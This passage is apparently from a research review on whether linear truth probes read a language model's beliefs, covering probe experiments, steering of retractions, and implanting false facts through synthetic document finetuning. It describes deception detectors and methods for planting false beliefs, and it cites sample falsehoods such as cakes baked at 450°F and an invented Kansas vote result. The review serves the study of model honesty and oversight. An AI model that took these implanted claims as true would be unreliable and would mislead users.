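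Some researchers had interpreted such gaps between output and probe as a sign that models output things they know to be false. *Cognitive Dissonance* calls a disagreement "deception" only if the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, and states that the term does not imply an intent to mislead. It uses "confabulation" for cases where the output is confidently wrong but the probe is unsure, and "heterogeneity" for cases where the probe does better on some kinds of question and the output on others.

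Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. Deception was common only on CREAK, where the probes also made many errors and the models' outputs were barely better than guessing. The researchers saw no striking changes when they tried other question formats, but thought it likely that better prompts existed and would change the results, especially on CREAK.

In many cases, the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence was closer to how often they were right. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 95%, while the probe gives the right one 55%. The probe's 55% is weak evidence that the model disbelieves its own answer. Even a confident disagreement may not show disbelief, because a probe trained on truth labels can correct errors that the model believes, as in the earlier example of marked misconceptions.

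The comparison also favoured the probes because they had been trained on labelled examples. After the researchers trained GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. Averaging the probe's probabilities with the model's output probabilities was more accurate than using the probe alone in four of the six cases, so the outputs must have contained some information that the linear probes missed.

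### Training a probe on the model's own errors

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) gave questions from ten datasets to two versions each of Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b, marked the models' own answers right or wrong, and trained linear probes on the activations to tell the two apart. The probes worked best on activations from the answer itself, such as the word "Hartford" in a long reply about the capital of Connecticut. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.85 there and 0.71 at the end of the reply.

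Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one with the highest probe score, which raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions, including those where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time but the right one at least once. The researchers conclude that a model may encode the correct answer and still consistently generate an incorrect one.

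The probe's training makes it likely to find correctness rather than belief. Suppose that belief means what the model says, and write b = 1 for an answer the model believes. Let m stand for any other feature in the activations, so that

score = βb + γm + c

The model gave every answer in the training set, so b is always 1 and βb adds the same amount to every score. Only γm can help separate right answers from wrong ones, and training therefore favours features that differ between them. With ordinary labelled statements, however, the model disbelieves most of the false ones, so b nearly matches the label and a probe can score well by reading b.

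The argument is weaker if belief means momentary judgement, which can vary among a model's own answers. A model may firmly recall one answer and give another as its best guess, and a probe could use that difference.

The feature m might also be the difficulty of the question. Orgad and colleagues' probe already had an AUROC of 0.76 at the end of the trivia question, before Mistral had written any of its answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes how a probe can predict correctness by detecting the date when a test set mixes easy questions about old events with questions about events after the model's training ended. The paper adds questions about obscure older facts that the model gets wrong, so that an early date no longer implies a correct answer. To control for other features of the question's text, it also fits a second classifier to the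 question's year, topic, length and keywords, and counts only the probe's advantage over that classifier as evidence of information inside the model. The experiment in which Orgad and colleagues' probe chose among 30 answers to the same question is better evidence than the AUROCs, because difficulty can't explain those choices.

Probes can also detect errors in longer reasoning. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that used only the text. For 65% of the incorrect reasoning, the model stated high confidence while the probe indicated an error. But shifting the activations away from the error direction improved accuracy by at most 4%. The model may not use what the probe detects, or a signal that an answer is wrong may not be enough to produce the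 right one.

Orgad and colleagues' probes mostly failed to transfer between different kinds of task, except when the tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. The probes often did better than chance on a new task, but rarely better than a score based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens. A probe trained on one task's errors may therefore have learned what mistakes look like in that task.

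### Errors that the model repeats

If probes trained on a model's own errors mainly detect guessing, they should do worse on errors that the model makes consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model gives an equivalent wrong answer in 15 further samples. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more. Tan and colleagues trained separate probes for the two kinds of error, with equal numbers of examples, and tested four models on trivia and science questions.

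Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, sorted errors by their cause. They gave 12,293 unfinished sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than correct answers do on average, they called it an associated error. Their example is "Chicago", which often appears near Obama's name. The other errors depended less on the name, as when a model completes a sentence about somebody it has little information about.

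| | Self-consistent or associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, probe tested on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Tan and colleagues, probe tested on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Cheang and colleagues, LLaMA-3-8B | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Cheang and colleagues, Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 0.92 |

*AUROC for separating errors from correct answers. The ranges cover four models and two datasets, and the rows for Cheang and colleagues give their probe on the last token.*

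We would expect a probe that reads belief to score 0.5 and one that reads the facts to score 1. All the scores on consistent and associated errors fall between these values. The probes were trained on the same kind of error they had to detect, with correctness as the label, which favoured reading the facts. The low scores suggest that when a model firmly gives a wrong answer, its activations contain less accessible information about the right one.

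Cheang and colleagues' other results help explain why the remaining errors are so easy to detect. For LLaMA, the subject's popularity on Wikipedia separated those errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, without using the model's activations. For associated errors, the AUROC was 0.48. A probe could therefore do well on most errors by detecting that the model has little information about the subject.

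Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. A model that recalls "Chicago" as readily as a correct answer may well believe "Chicago" is correct, so their result is compatible with probes reading either belief or association. They labelled errors by what the model said and how strongly it relied on the name. Neither they nor Tan and colleagues checked whether the model would contradict the error when asked about the fact separately.

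Tan and colleagues improved detection by having a second model read the first model's answers and adding a probe on the second model's activations. For Qwen2.5-7b's self-consistent errors on science questions, a probe on its own activations had an AUROC of 0.825, while one on Llama3.1-70b's activations had 0.874. Different models seldom share these errors. Llama3.1-70b consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. The second probe may well detect errors better, but it can't be detecting the first model's belief, because it reads a different model's activations.

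### Answers that the model takes back

Yang and Jia did compare errors with the model's separate answers. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B on two kinds of question that models often get wrong. The Wikidata questions ask for a person with a given profession and birthplace. The Celebrity questions ask for a child of a named person, such as Joe Jackson. Models get these wrong more often than questions that ask for a celebrity's parent.

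Yang and Jia sampled answers from each model and then asked the model factual questions about each answer, such as where the person was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies conflicted with the original request, and a correct answer only if the model got all the factual questions right. The models gave too few correct answers, so Yang and Jia supplied some themselves.

Each test example places an answer in the model's reply and lets the model continue. The model can stop, carry on as if the answer were right, or retract it, for instance by adding that the person was born somewhere else. Another model judged which continuations were retractions and agreed with people on 77 of 80 examples. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the model retracts, and precision is the share of retractions that concern wrong answers.

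The three smaller models retracted at most 26% of their wrong answers (recall), while Llama3.1-70B retracted 53% of its wrong answers on its own Wikidata set. The smaller models' precision ranged from 77% to 99%, so they seldom retracted a correct answer.

To find out why retractions were so rare, Yang and Jia trained linear probes on 2,400 answers to trivia, science and web-search questions. Half the answers were correct, and GPT-4-turbo wrote the incorrect half. The training data contained no retractions and no examples from the two test sets. On the test sets, the probes were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, but from the middle layers on they were much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. The pattern was weaker in the larger Llama. In Llama3.1-8B, measures of the model's uncertainty barely predicted retraction, with AUROCs between 0.505 and 0.533.

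Yang and Jia then tested whether the direction they had found affects retraction. They took the difference v between the average activations for correct and incorrect answers in the outside questions, and changed the activation at the last token of each test answer to

h′ = h ± αv

where α sets the strength. Adding αv should make the model treat its answer as correct, and subtracting it should make the model treat the answer as incorrect. The table gives the share of wrong answers that each model retracted.

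| | No steering | Negative steering (−αv) | Positive steering (+αv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama3.1-8B, Wikidata** | 25.8% | 92.7% | 0.7% |
| **Llama3.1-8B, Celebrity** | 14.8% | 76.8% | 2.9% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, Wikidata** | 11.2% | 83.6% | 1.3% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, Celebrity** | 2.9% | 70.0% | 0.9% |
| **Olmo2-7B, Wikidata** | 13.2% | 76.2% | 0.2% |
| **Olmo2-7B, Celebrity** | 1.5% | 74.2% | 0.0% |

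The models retracted over 70% of all answers, correct and incorrect, under negative steering and almost none under positive steering. Negative steering doesn't help a model recognize its mistakes. On the Wikidata set, Llama's precision fell from 90% to 52%, which means it also took back about 87% of its correct answers. The steering seems to change how the model treats both right and wrong answers.

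Part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing after its answer. Without steering, Llama stopped immediately after 74% of the Wikidata answers, so it had no chance to retract them. Under negative steering it almost never stopped there, and typically added details such as a birthplace. But steering still had a large effect when Yang and Jia added the word "is" after the answer to force the model to continue.

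### Belief or a failure to transfer

Yang and Jia conclude that the models believe their wrong answers when they give them, and so rarely retract them. But the probes may have scored poorly on correctness because they failed to transfer to the new questions, as truth probes often do. In that case, the poor score would not be evidence of what the models believed.

A probe that had picked up nothing relevant would also have been bad at predicting retraction. We can work out what to expect from a probe that reads only whether the model is about to retract. If it gives one score to all the answers that the model will retract and a higher score to all the others, then

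AUROC for correctness = ½ + ½ (share of wrong answers retracted − share of correct answers retracted)

On the Wikidata set, Llama retracted 25.8% of its wrong answers and, judging by its precision, about 2.8% of its correct ones. A probe that tracked retraction perfectly would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.61 for correctness (½ + ½ (0.258 − 0.028)). A probe that read the facts perfectly would have an AUROC of 1 for correctness but only about 0.73 for retraction. Yang and Jia found that the probes predict retraction better than correctness, which fits a probe that tracks retraction and not one that reads the facts.

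The effect of further training is also evidence against a simple failure to transfer. Yang and Jia trained Llama to add "is the correct answer" or "is not the correct answer" as appropriate, which raised recall on the Wikidata set to 85%. The original probes, without retraining, then became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yang and Jia interpret this as the model forming more accurate beliefs. But by the formula above, a probe that detected only the coming retraction would also improve, from about 0.61 to 0.80.

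Still, the activations did contain information about correctness that the first probes missed. Yang and Jia trained a separate probe on Llama's own right and wrong answers, and it classified 82% of answers of the same kind correctly. If its correct examples included answers that the researchers supplied, it may have scored higher partly by detecting which answers Llama would not have written. But the result fits those of Orgad and colleagues.

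Steering also works with more than one direction connected with correctness, so the results are less specific than they first appear. Yang and Jia tried a direction based on the difference between right and wrong answers in the Wikidata training set, and it raised Llama's recall on the test set to 79%. The direction from the outside questions worked better, particularly on the Celebrity set, where it raised recall to 77%, compared with 56% for the Wikidata direction.

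A more serious problem for their conclusion is that adding the word "is" after the answer, without any steering, increased Llama's recall on the Wikidata set from 26% to 57%. Information flows only forwards in these models, so the activation at the end of the answer is the same whether or not "is" follows. For at least 31% of the wrong answers, then, the model retracted the answer only when "is" was added, although its internal state at the answer was the same. Its judgement at that point can't fully explain why it didn't retract. There was no such increase on the Celebrity set, so a firm momentary belief remains a possible explanation there.

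Yang and Jia kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately, so its separate replies match the facts throughout the test set. If those replies show what the model believes, it isn't mistaken about these statements, and the experiments can't separate its belief from the facts. The probes' results are evidence about the model's momentary judgement, and the study's only independent sign of that judgement is whether the model retracts its answer.

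### Commitment to an answer

A state that predicts and influences retraction could represent the answer as true or represent the model's readiness to stand by it. People can commit to a guess without believing it, and a model might do something similar. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence is a much better predictor of whether it will later give its answer or abstain than of whether the answer is right. Activations just after the answer encoded that later decision, and steering along a direction associated with stated confidence changed how often Gemma 4 abstained. By contrast, the probabilities of the answer's tokens predicted abstention about as well as they predicted correctness.

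Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tested whether a probe's output reflects a model's commitment to its answer during a conversation. He trained a probe on whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions were correct, then applied it without retraining after the user had replied. When the user simply asked again and the model was still wrong, the probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose by 0.32 on average, even on questions absent from the probe's training data. Probes trained on shuffled labels showed no comparable rise. The estimate also rose when the model switched to a correct answer supplied by the user, and fell when the user talked the model out of a correct answer. Tran concludes that the probe tracks the answer the model keeps, not the truth.

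This result is exploratory and holds for few models. Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise, but on new questions the effect disappeared, reversed or depended on the user's message in the other four models that Tran checked. Reading the same answer a second time might also lead a model to represent it as more likely to be true, in which case the probe could be following a change in the model's belief.

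Tran's data also show that a persistent error needn't be a confident one, even if it looks like a settled false belief. When the user asked again, Qwen was still wrong on 81 questions and gave an identical answer on 67 of them. A fresh conversation corrected none of these errors. When Tran told the model it could abstain if it wasn't confident, it abstained on 94% of those questions, compared with 62% of the questions it had answered correctly both times.

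## False facts trained into the model

Researchers can train a model to believe a false claim they choose, instead of relying on its natural errors, and apply a truth probe before and after. The claim is still false after training, so a probe that reads the facts should keep classifying it as false, while one that reads the model's belief should switch to classifying it as true.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to believe, among other things, that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Comparing the probe's output on the same claim before and after this training rules out the claim's topic, wording and difficulty as explanations for any change.

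Implanting a false claim can separate a model's belief from the facts, but it doesn't by itself separate belief from word association. The training also puts "cake" and "450°F" together thousands of times, so a probe that reads word association should switch too.

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim by synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on generated documents that treat a claim as true. They proceeded as follows:

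1. They prepared a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. In the one for cakes, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. The description settles questions that the bare claim leaves open. For the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, for example, it can specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length.
2. A language model listed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, came up with ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them. They averaged about 500 tokens.
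3. The researchers put the same tag at the start of all 40,000 documents and added 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the finetuned model tended to bring up the claim in reply to unrelated questions.
4. They trained the model to predict the next token throughout these 80,000 texts, except for the tag itself.

The documents worked better when they agreed closely with the description, but how realistic they were mattered much less. Variety also mattered. Models trained on paraphrases of the description did about as well on direct questions as models trained on varied documents, but they applied the claim much less often in tasks only indirectly related to it.

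### Testing the belief through behaviour

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims and sorted them by how plausible each was beforehand. Some concern events after the model's training data end, such as the claim that the uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024. Others concern recent events that the training data cover, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022. "Subtle" claims are technical falsehoods that sound plausible, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. "Egregious" claims, such as the cake temperature and the inverse cube law, contradict basic knowledge.

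They compared document finetuning with two other methods, prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the most effective. AlphaEdit is a mechanistic editing method that changes the weights in a single layer so that the model associates a subject, such as the best temperature for baking a cake, with a new object.

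The study measured how deeply a model believes a claim by checking whether it uses the claim in related tasks (generality), whether it keeps to the claim when challenged (robustness), and whether its activations on the claim resemble those on true statements. The generality tests for the cake claim never mention it. The model has to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Both the finetuned and the prompted models used most of the implanted claims in tasks like these, though they used the egregious ones less. Mechanistic editing did poorly on all the measures.

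When researchers challenged the false claims, the finetuned models mostly kept to them, while the prompted models often gave them up. In one test, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. In others, they asked it to find the mistake in a text that assumed the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. One claim was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022, when in fact they rejected it. When the researchers asked the prompted model what was false in its answer, it gave the real result, with 59% of voters against. In a debate, the finetuned model defended the invented 52–48 vote and cited high turnout in rural counties.

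Longer reasoning made almost no difference. In one example, a finetuned Qwen3-32B noted that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F. However, the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, then correctly called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* treats such inconsistency as normal and argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that researchers can easily check.

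Plausibility affected the results throughout. When the original model had to choose between the false answer and the true one, the probability it gave the false answer explained around 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted much less.

### What truth probes read after the training

For the third measure, Slocum and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on the finetuned model's layer 35 activations, using 200 statements unrelated to the implanted claims. Each statement gives a fact about something, such as that Líneas Aéreas La Urraca was a Colombian airline, followed by a reply that categorizes that thing correctly ("company") or incorrectly ("plant"). The probes also distinguished Marks and Tegmark's true statements from their false ones.

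The researchers then applied the probes to multiple-choice questions about each implanted claim, pairing every question with two replies, one giving the implanted answer and the other the original answer. They counted a reversal only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the original one as false. After document finetuning, the reversal rate was high for all but the most egregious claims. This is good evidence against the view that these probes read the facts, because they classified false claims as true once the model had come to assert them, even though their training labels came from the facts.

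Prompting also produced a high rate of reversals, although the same models readily abandoned the claims when challenged. This makes it harder to say what the probes read. The table gives the output we would expect on "Cakes bake at 450°F" if the probe read only one thing.

| What the probe reads | Original model | After document finetuning | Original model with a persuasive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
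| The facts | False | False | False |
| The default belief | False | True | False |
| Association between cakes and 450°F | False | True | Unclear |
| Agreement with the answer the model would give | False | True | True |

The last row fits the results for prompting and finetuning best. In a multiple-choice question, the model can work out its answer before it processes the reply, so the activation at the reply may encode whether the reply matches that answer. Alternatively, a persuasive prompt may change what the model believes, but only until someone objects. When Slocum and colleagues added the warning about false training, the reversals became rarer, more so for prompted models than for finetuned ones. The probe's output therefore moved in the same direction as the models' answers, as both explanations predict.

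The results also depended on the question format. On ordinary chat replies, the reversal rates after prompting and finetuning were more moderate, and the rate was also high for the original model, which had no implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the probes transferred poorly to that format.

### Searching for a remaining difference

A probe trained on general knowledge might miss another direction along which implanted claims differ from genuine knowledge. To search for one, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. For each of the 60 facts, they trained a probe on questions about the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. The labels followed the truth, so the implanted falsehoods were marked false in the training data, and the probe could learn whatever they had in common.

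These "adversarial" probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but failed on all the claims about events after the training data and on three of the five claims about earlier events.

The failures on later events are weaker evidence than those on earlier events. The model had never processed any text about what really happened later, so its activations may have contained nothing that could show that the claims were false. The true events were also surprising, and the original model already tended to give the false answers. The model's original training data did contradict the three claims about earlier events, but the researchers still couldn't find a linear difference between those falsehoods and real knowledge, at least with this method.

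Even where the adversarial probes succeeded, the model may have believed the claim, as it did the marked misconceptions in the earlier example. Slocum and colleagues broke the direction of one adversarial probe down into more interpretable features. Some respond to false statements, but others respond to hypothetical scenarios or to things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than web pages do, so the probe may have detected that the model had learned the claim as a surprising one. The 20 implanted true facts control for this only if their documents expressed surprise just as often.

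The standard probes classified many implanted claims as true, while the adversarial probes could distinguish most such claims from genuine knowledge. If both results hold in a single model, its activations contain a sign that an implanted claim is false or unusual, and the standard probe doesn't use it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the standard probes were tested on a 70-billion-parameter model with one implanted fact and the adversarial probes on an 8-billion-parameter model with 40.

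### False facts supplied in the prompt

Document finetuning requires a new training run for every claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the tagged fact placed before each document, and then tested it on false facts absent from training. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the rate of such answers rose from 9% for the original model to 86% after training on 10,000 facts.

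The belief was weaker when the user challenged it. In one test, the user asks whether the claim is accurate, then says that reliable sources contradict it, and finally says that authoritative references state the opposite. The trained model still asserted the claim at the end of 47% of these conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models finetuned on a single claim kept asserting it more often. Using a larger model may not help. The larger Qwen3.6-27B learned to act on the facts, but it usually mentioned the prompt as their source.

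Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's activations with a method that needs no truth labels. Their Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation in a middle layer makes the model more likely to produce. They counted how many of the top ten words were ones such as "false" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. Just after a false fact in the tag, the count averaged 0.534 for the original model and 0.013 for the trained one. After a true fact, it averaged 0.007 for the original model and 0.010 for the trained one.

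However, a low count is weak evidence of belief. When Sutradhar and Roger put Marks and Tegmark's false statements in the prompt without the tag marking them as facts, the count was 1.74 for the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones. The training had evidently made such words rarer even without the tag. The count also didn't help predict which claims the trained model would defend. Its AUROC for separating claims the model never held to the end from those it sometimes did was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

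### Certifying the belief without the probe

Slocum and colleagues count a probe's output as part of the evidence that a model believes a claim. Citing the same output to show that truth probes read belief would be circular. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking an implanted belief takes essentially the same methods as checking any other, so finetuning doesn't remove the need for an independent test.

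Researchers can avoid this problem by deciding from behaviour alone which claims the model believes before they apply the probe. They can use the tests of generality and robustness for this, since neither involves a probe. Claims that the training failed to implant are as useful as those it implanted. When all the claims have had the same kind of training on the same number of documents, a probe that reads belief should classify a claim as true if the model defends it and false if the model rejects it. The results of Slocum and colleagues are consistent with this prediction, because the egregious claims gave the weakest results both in the behavioural tests and with the standard probe.

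Behavioural tests can show that a model believes something only if the training didn't target those tests. Sutradhar and Roger trained their model a second time, using reinforcement learning to reward it for acting on the fact without mentioning the prompt. The share of claims it defended to the end rose from 47% to 55%. But the reward was close to their definition of belief, and they acknowledge that the model may simply have learned to stop mentioning the prompt.

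### Traces of the finetuning

Training on a narrow topic also leaves marks in a model's activations that are unrelated to whether a claim is true. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 finetuned models, 20 of them trained on false facts, with their originals. They ran each pair on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations on the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the finetuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its finetuning data. An automated investigator given these results identified the general subject of the finetuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best investigator that could only chat with the models.

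A truth probe might react to such a trace. Suppose that finetuning adds the same vector δ to every activation. The probe's score for a statement then becomes

w·(h + δ) + b = (w·h + b) + w·δ

so every score moves by the same amount, w·δ. If the original scores were 2 for the 350°F answer and −2 for the 450°F answer, and w·δ is 3, the new scores are 5 and 1. The probe now classifies both as true, but 350°F still scores higher, and no value of w·δ can change that. The requirement that the probe reverse both answers therefore rules out a constant trace as the explanation. Training the probe on the finetuned model also helps, because the fitted value of b can absorb the shift.

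Traces are a bigger problem for the adversarial probes, which look for anything that distinguishes the implanted claims. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting and found that mixing in unrelated text mostly removed them, sometimes at the expense of a weaker implanted belief. Slocum and colleagues mixed in web pages in their main experiments, but not when they implanted 40 facts at once, to save computation. As a safeguard, they included 20 true facts implanted in the same way. A probe that relied on signs of synthetic training would classify these as false too, and training would penalize it for that. When they removed the true facts from the probe's training data, the probe detected more of the false claims about earlier events, so the activations contained traces that it could use.

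Finetuning can also change more than the intended belief. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The original model gave an average probability of 0.008 that they were, and models finetuned on a single false fact gave 0.343. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes a small experiment that measured beliefs with probes. Finetuning a 3-billion-parameter model shifted control beliefs that should have stayed the same. In an 8-billion-parameter model, those beliefs shifted less, but the new belief didn't always extend to related claims. Researchers therefore also need to apply the probe to unrelated false statements. If it classifies many of those as true, its output on the cake claim is weak evidence about that claim in particular.

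None of these controls separates belief from association, because training on the documents strengthens both the belief and the link between cakes and 450°F. Separating them would require training that repeats the claim without producing the belief, which Slocum and colleagues found a way to do. They trained a model on chats that asserted the claim, each beginning with a system prompt that called it false and told the model to pretend otherwise. The trained model stopped asserting the claim when that prompt was removed. (Labelling the documents as false had prevented belief only for egregious claims.) On the chat-trained model, a truth probe that reads belief should classify the claim as false, and one that reads association should classify it as true if the association persists without the system prompt.

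## How context and role-play change the probe's reading

Even without finetuning, a probe's score for a sentence can change when the text before it changes. Researchers usually fit probes on statements with little or no preceding text. If the score changes during a conversation, the model may have changed its belief, perhaps only for that conversation. The score may instead reflect what a speaker in the text believes. Or the text may have altered the activations in ways unrelated to truth, so that a probe fitted on isolated statements no longer works.

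A probe's reading should sometimes change with the context. "The chest is empty" can't be true or false until we know which chest it is about. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes probes that use a model's activations on a short text to predict whether statements like this one, or "The chest contains a key", are true according to the text. A model has no lasting belief about an invented chest, so a probe can only get these statements right by tracking what the text says.

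### Premises and hypotheses

In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Schouten, Bloem and colleagues measured how much a truth probe's output on one statement, the hypothesis, depends on an earlier one, the premise. In one dataset, both describe a picture the model has no access to. The premise might be "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis "The children are wet". The other dataset has school science questions, which the model may be able to answer without the premise. For a question about when New York has its shortest days, one premise is that New York is in the northern hemisphere.

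The researchers labelled each premise and hypothesis "correct" or "incorrect" in the prompt, so they could deny a statement without rewording it. They fitted some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses that followed a premise marked correct. The table gives the average probability that their logistic regression probes on Llama2-7b assigned to the hypothesis.

| | Supporting premise, "correct" | Supporting premise, "incorrect" | No premise | Contradicting premise, "incorrect" | Contradicting premise, "correct" |
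|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Science, fitted without premises** | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| **Science, fitted with premises** | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| **Pictures, fitted without premises** | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| **Pictures, fitted with premises** | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Schouten and colleagues found that premises marked correct moved a probe's output in the right direction, even when the probe was fitted without premises. At every layer where a probe did better than chance, the premise affected its output. So none of their probes isolated a judgement that stays fixed regardless of the text.

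A model could accept what the text says about a premise or rely on its own view of it. Suppose a probe scores a hypothesis 0.5 on its own, 0.9 after a supporting premise marked correct, and 0.6 after the same premise marked incorrect. The premise effect is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the model accepts what the text says, marking the premise incorrect should remove its support and return the score to 0.5 or lower. The score of 0.6 is then too high by at least 0.1, an error of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. If the model relies on its own view, the word "incorrect" should make no difference and the score should have stayed at 0.9. The score of 0.6 is then too low by 0.3, an error of 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

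For the science probe fitted with premises, the average error was 0.08 if we assume the model accepts what the text states and 1.16 if we assume it relies on its own view. For the picture probe, the errors were 0.79 and 0.28. We would expect the opposite from a belief, because the model has some information of its own about New York and none about the picture, so it has more reason to accept the text about the picture. Association is a simpler explanation for the picture results. Any mention of children playing in water makes "The children are wet" fit the text better, even if the prompt labels the description incorrect. The hypotheses may also contribute, because people can partly predict this dataset's labels without seeing the premise.

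Irrelevant text affected the probes too. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or with unrelated sentences. This changed the output about as much as the real premise had for many of the probes fitted without premises, and a little over half as much for the science probe fitted with premises.

Researchers also tested whether Llama2-13b uses the probe's direction to relate a premise to a hypothesis. They shifted the activations at the end of premises marked correct towards the false side of this direction, then read the hypothesis along the same direction. The probe's probability fell by up to about ten percentage points for hypotheses that the premise supported, and rose for hypotheses that it contradicted. If the model had only copied the change forward from the premise, the probability would have fallen for both kinds. The model therefore seems to use something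 along this direction when it relates a statement to earlier text, though the small effect suggests that it also uses other information.

### Answers that invert over a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found complete reversals in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They put yes-no questions to the model, supplied each possible answer as its reply, and trained a logistic regression on the activation at "Yes" or "No" to separate factual answers from non-factual ones. For each set of questions, they computed

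margin = sum over questions of [score(factual answer) − score(non-factual answer)]

If a conversation raised every score equally, the margin would not change. A negative margin means the probe mostly ranks the answers in the wrong order.

After a short exchange in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model's turns in the prompt gave two false answers, the probe's margin on basic science questions became negative. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe was detecting which answer was appropriate, not which was factual. They added opposite-day examples to the training data, labelled according to the facts, and used the resulting probe for the rest of the study.

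Then they gave Gemma two conversations it had not written, presented as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin on general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, but the margin on questions about each conversation's topic became negative. Gemma's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on the science questions fell only from 99% to 95% after either conversation, but its accuracy on the questions about consciousness fell from 86.4% to 36.4%, and on those about chakras from 77.8% to 0%.

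The stable readings on science questions suggest that long conversations don't simply break the probe. This evidence is slightly weaker than it appears, because the researchers chose the layer partly by how well probes performed on general questions after these same conversations. But the reversals appeared across layers, from about a third of the way through the model, where a probe could first reliably separate factual from non-factual answers, through the later layers.

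The readings reversed in a similar way when Lampinen and colleagues kept the user's side of the consciousness conversation but let Gemma write its own replies instead of replaying another model's words. In another script, two language models argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings switched back and forth as Gemma took each side. Stories had much less effect. When Gemma's side of the prompt contained a story about a civilization inside the sun, readings on questions about the story barely changed. They changed somewhat more when the story was about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious.

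Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing, and that its beliefs haven't fundamentally changed. Their best evidence is the argument between two models, because a model persuaded by one side probably would not switch back at every turn. The questions about consciousness are harder to interpret than those about chakras. The "you" in "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) could mean Gemma or the character it is playing, and "yes" might be the right answer for the character.

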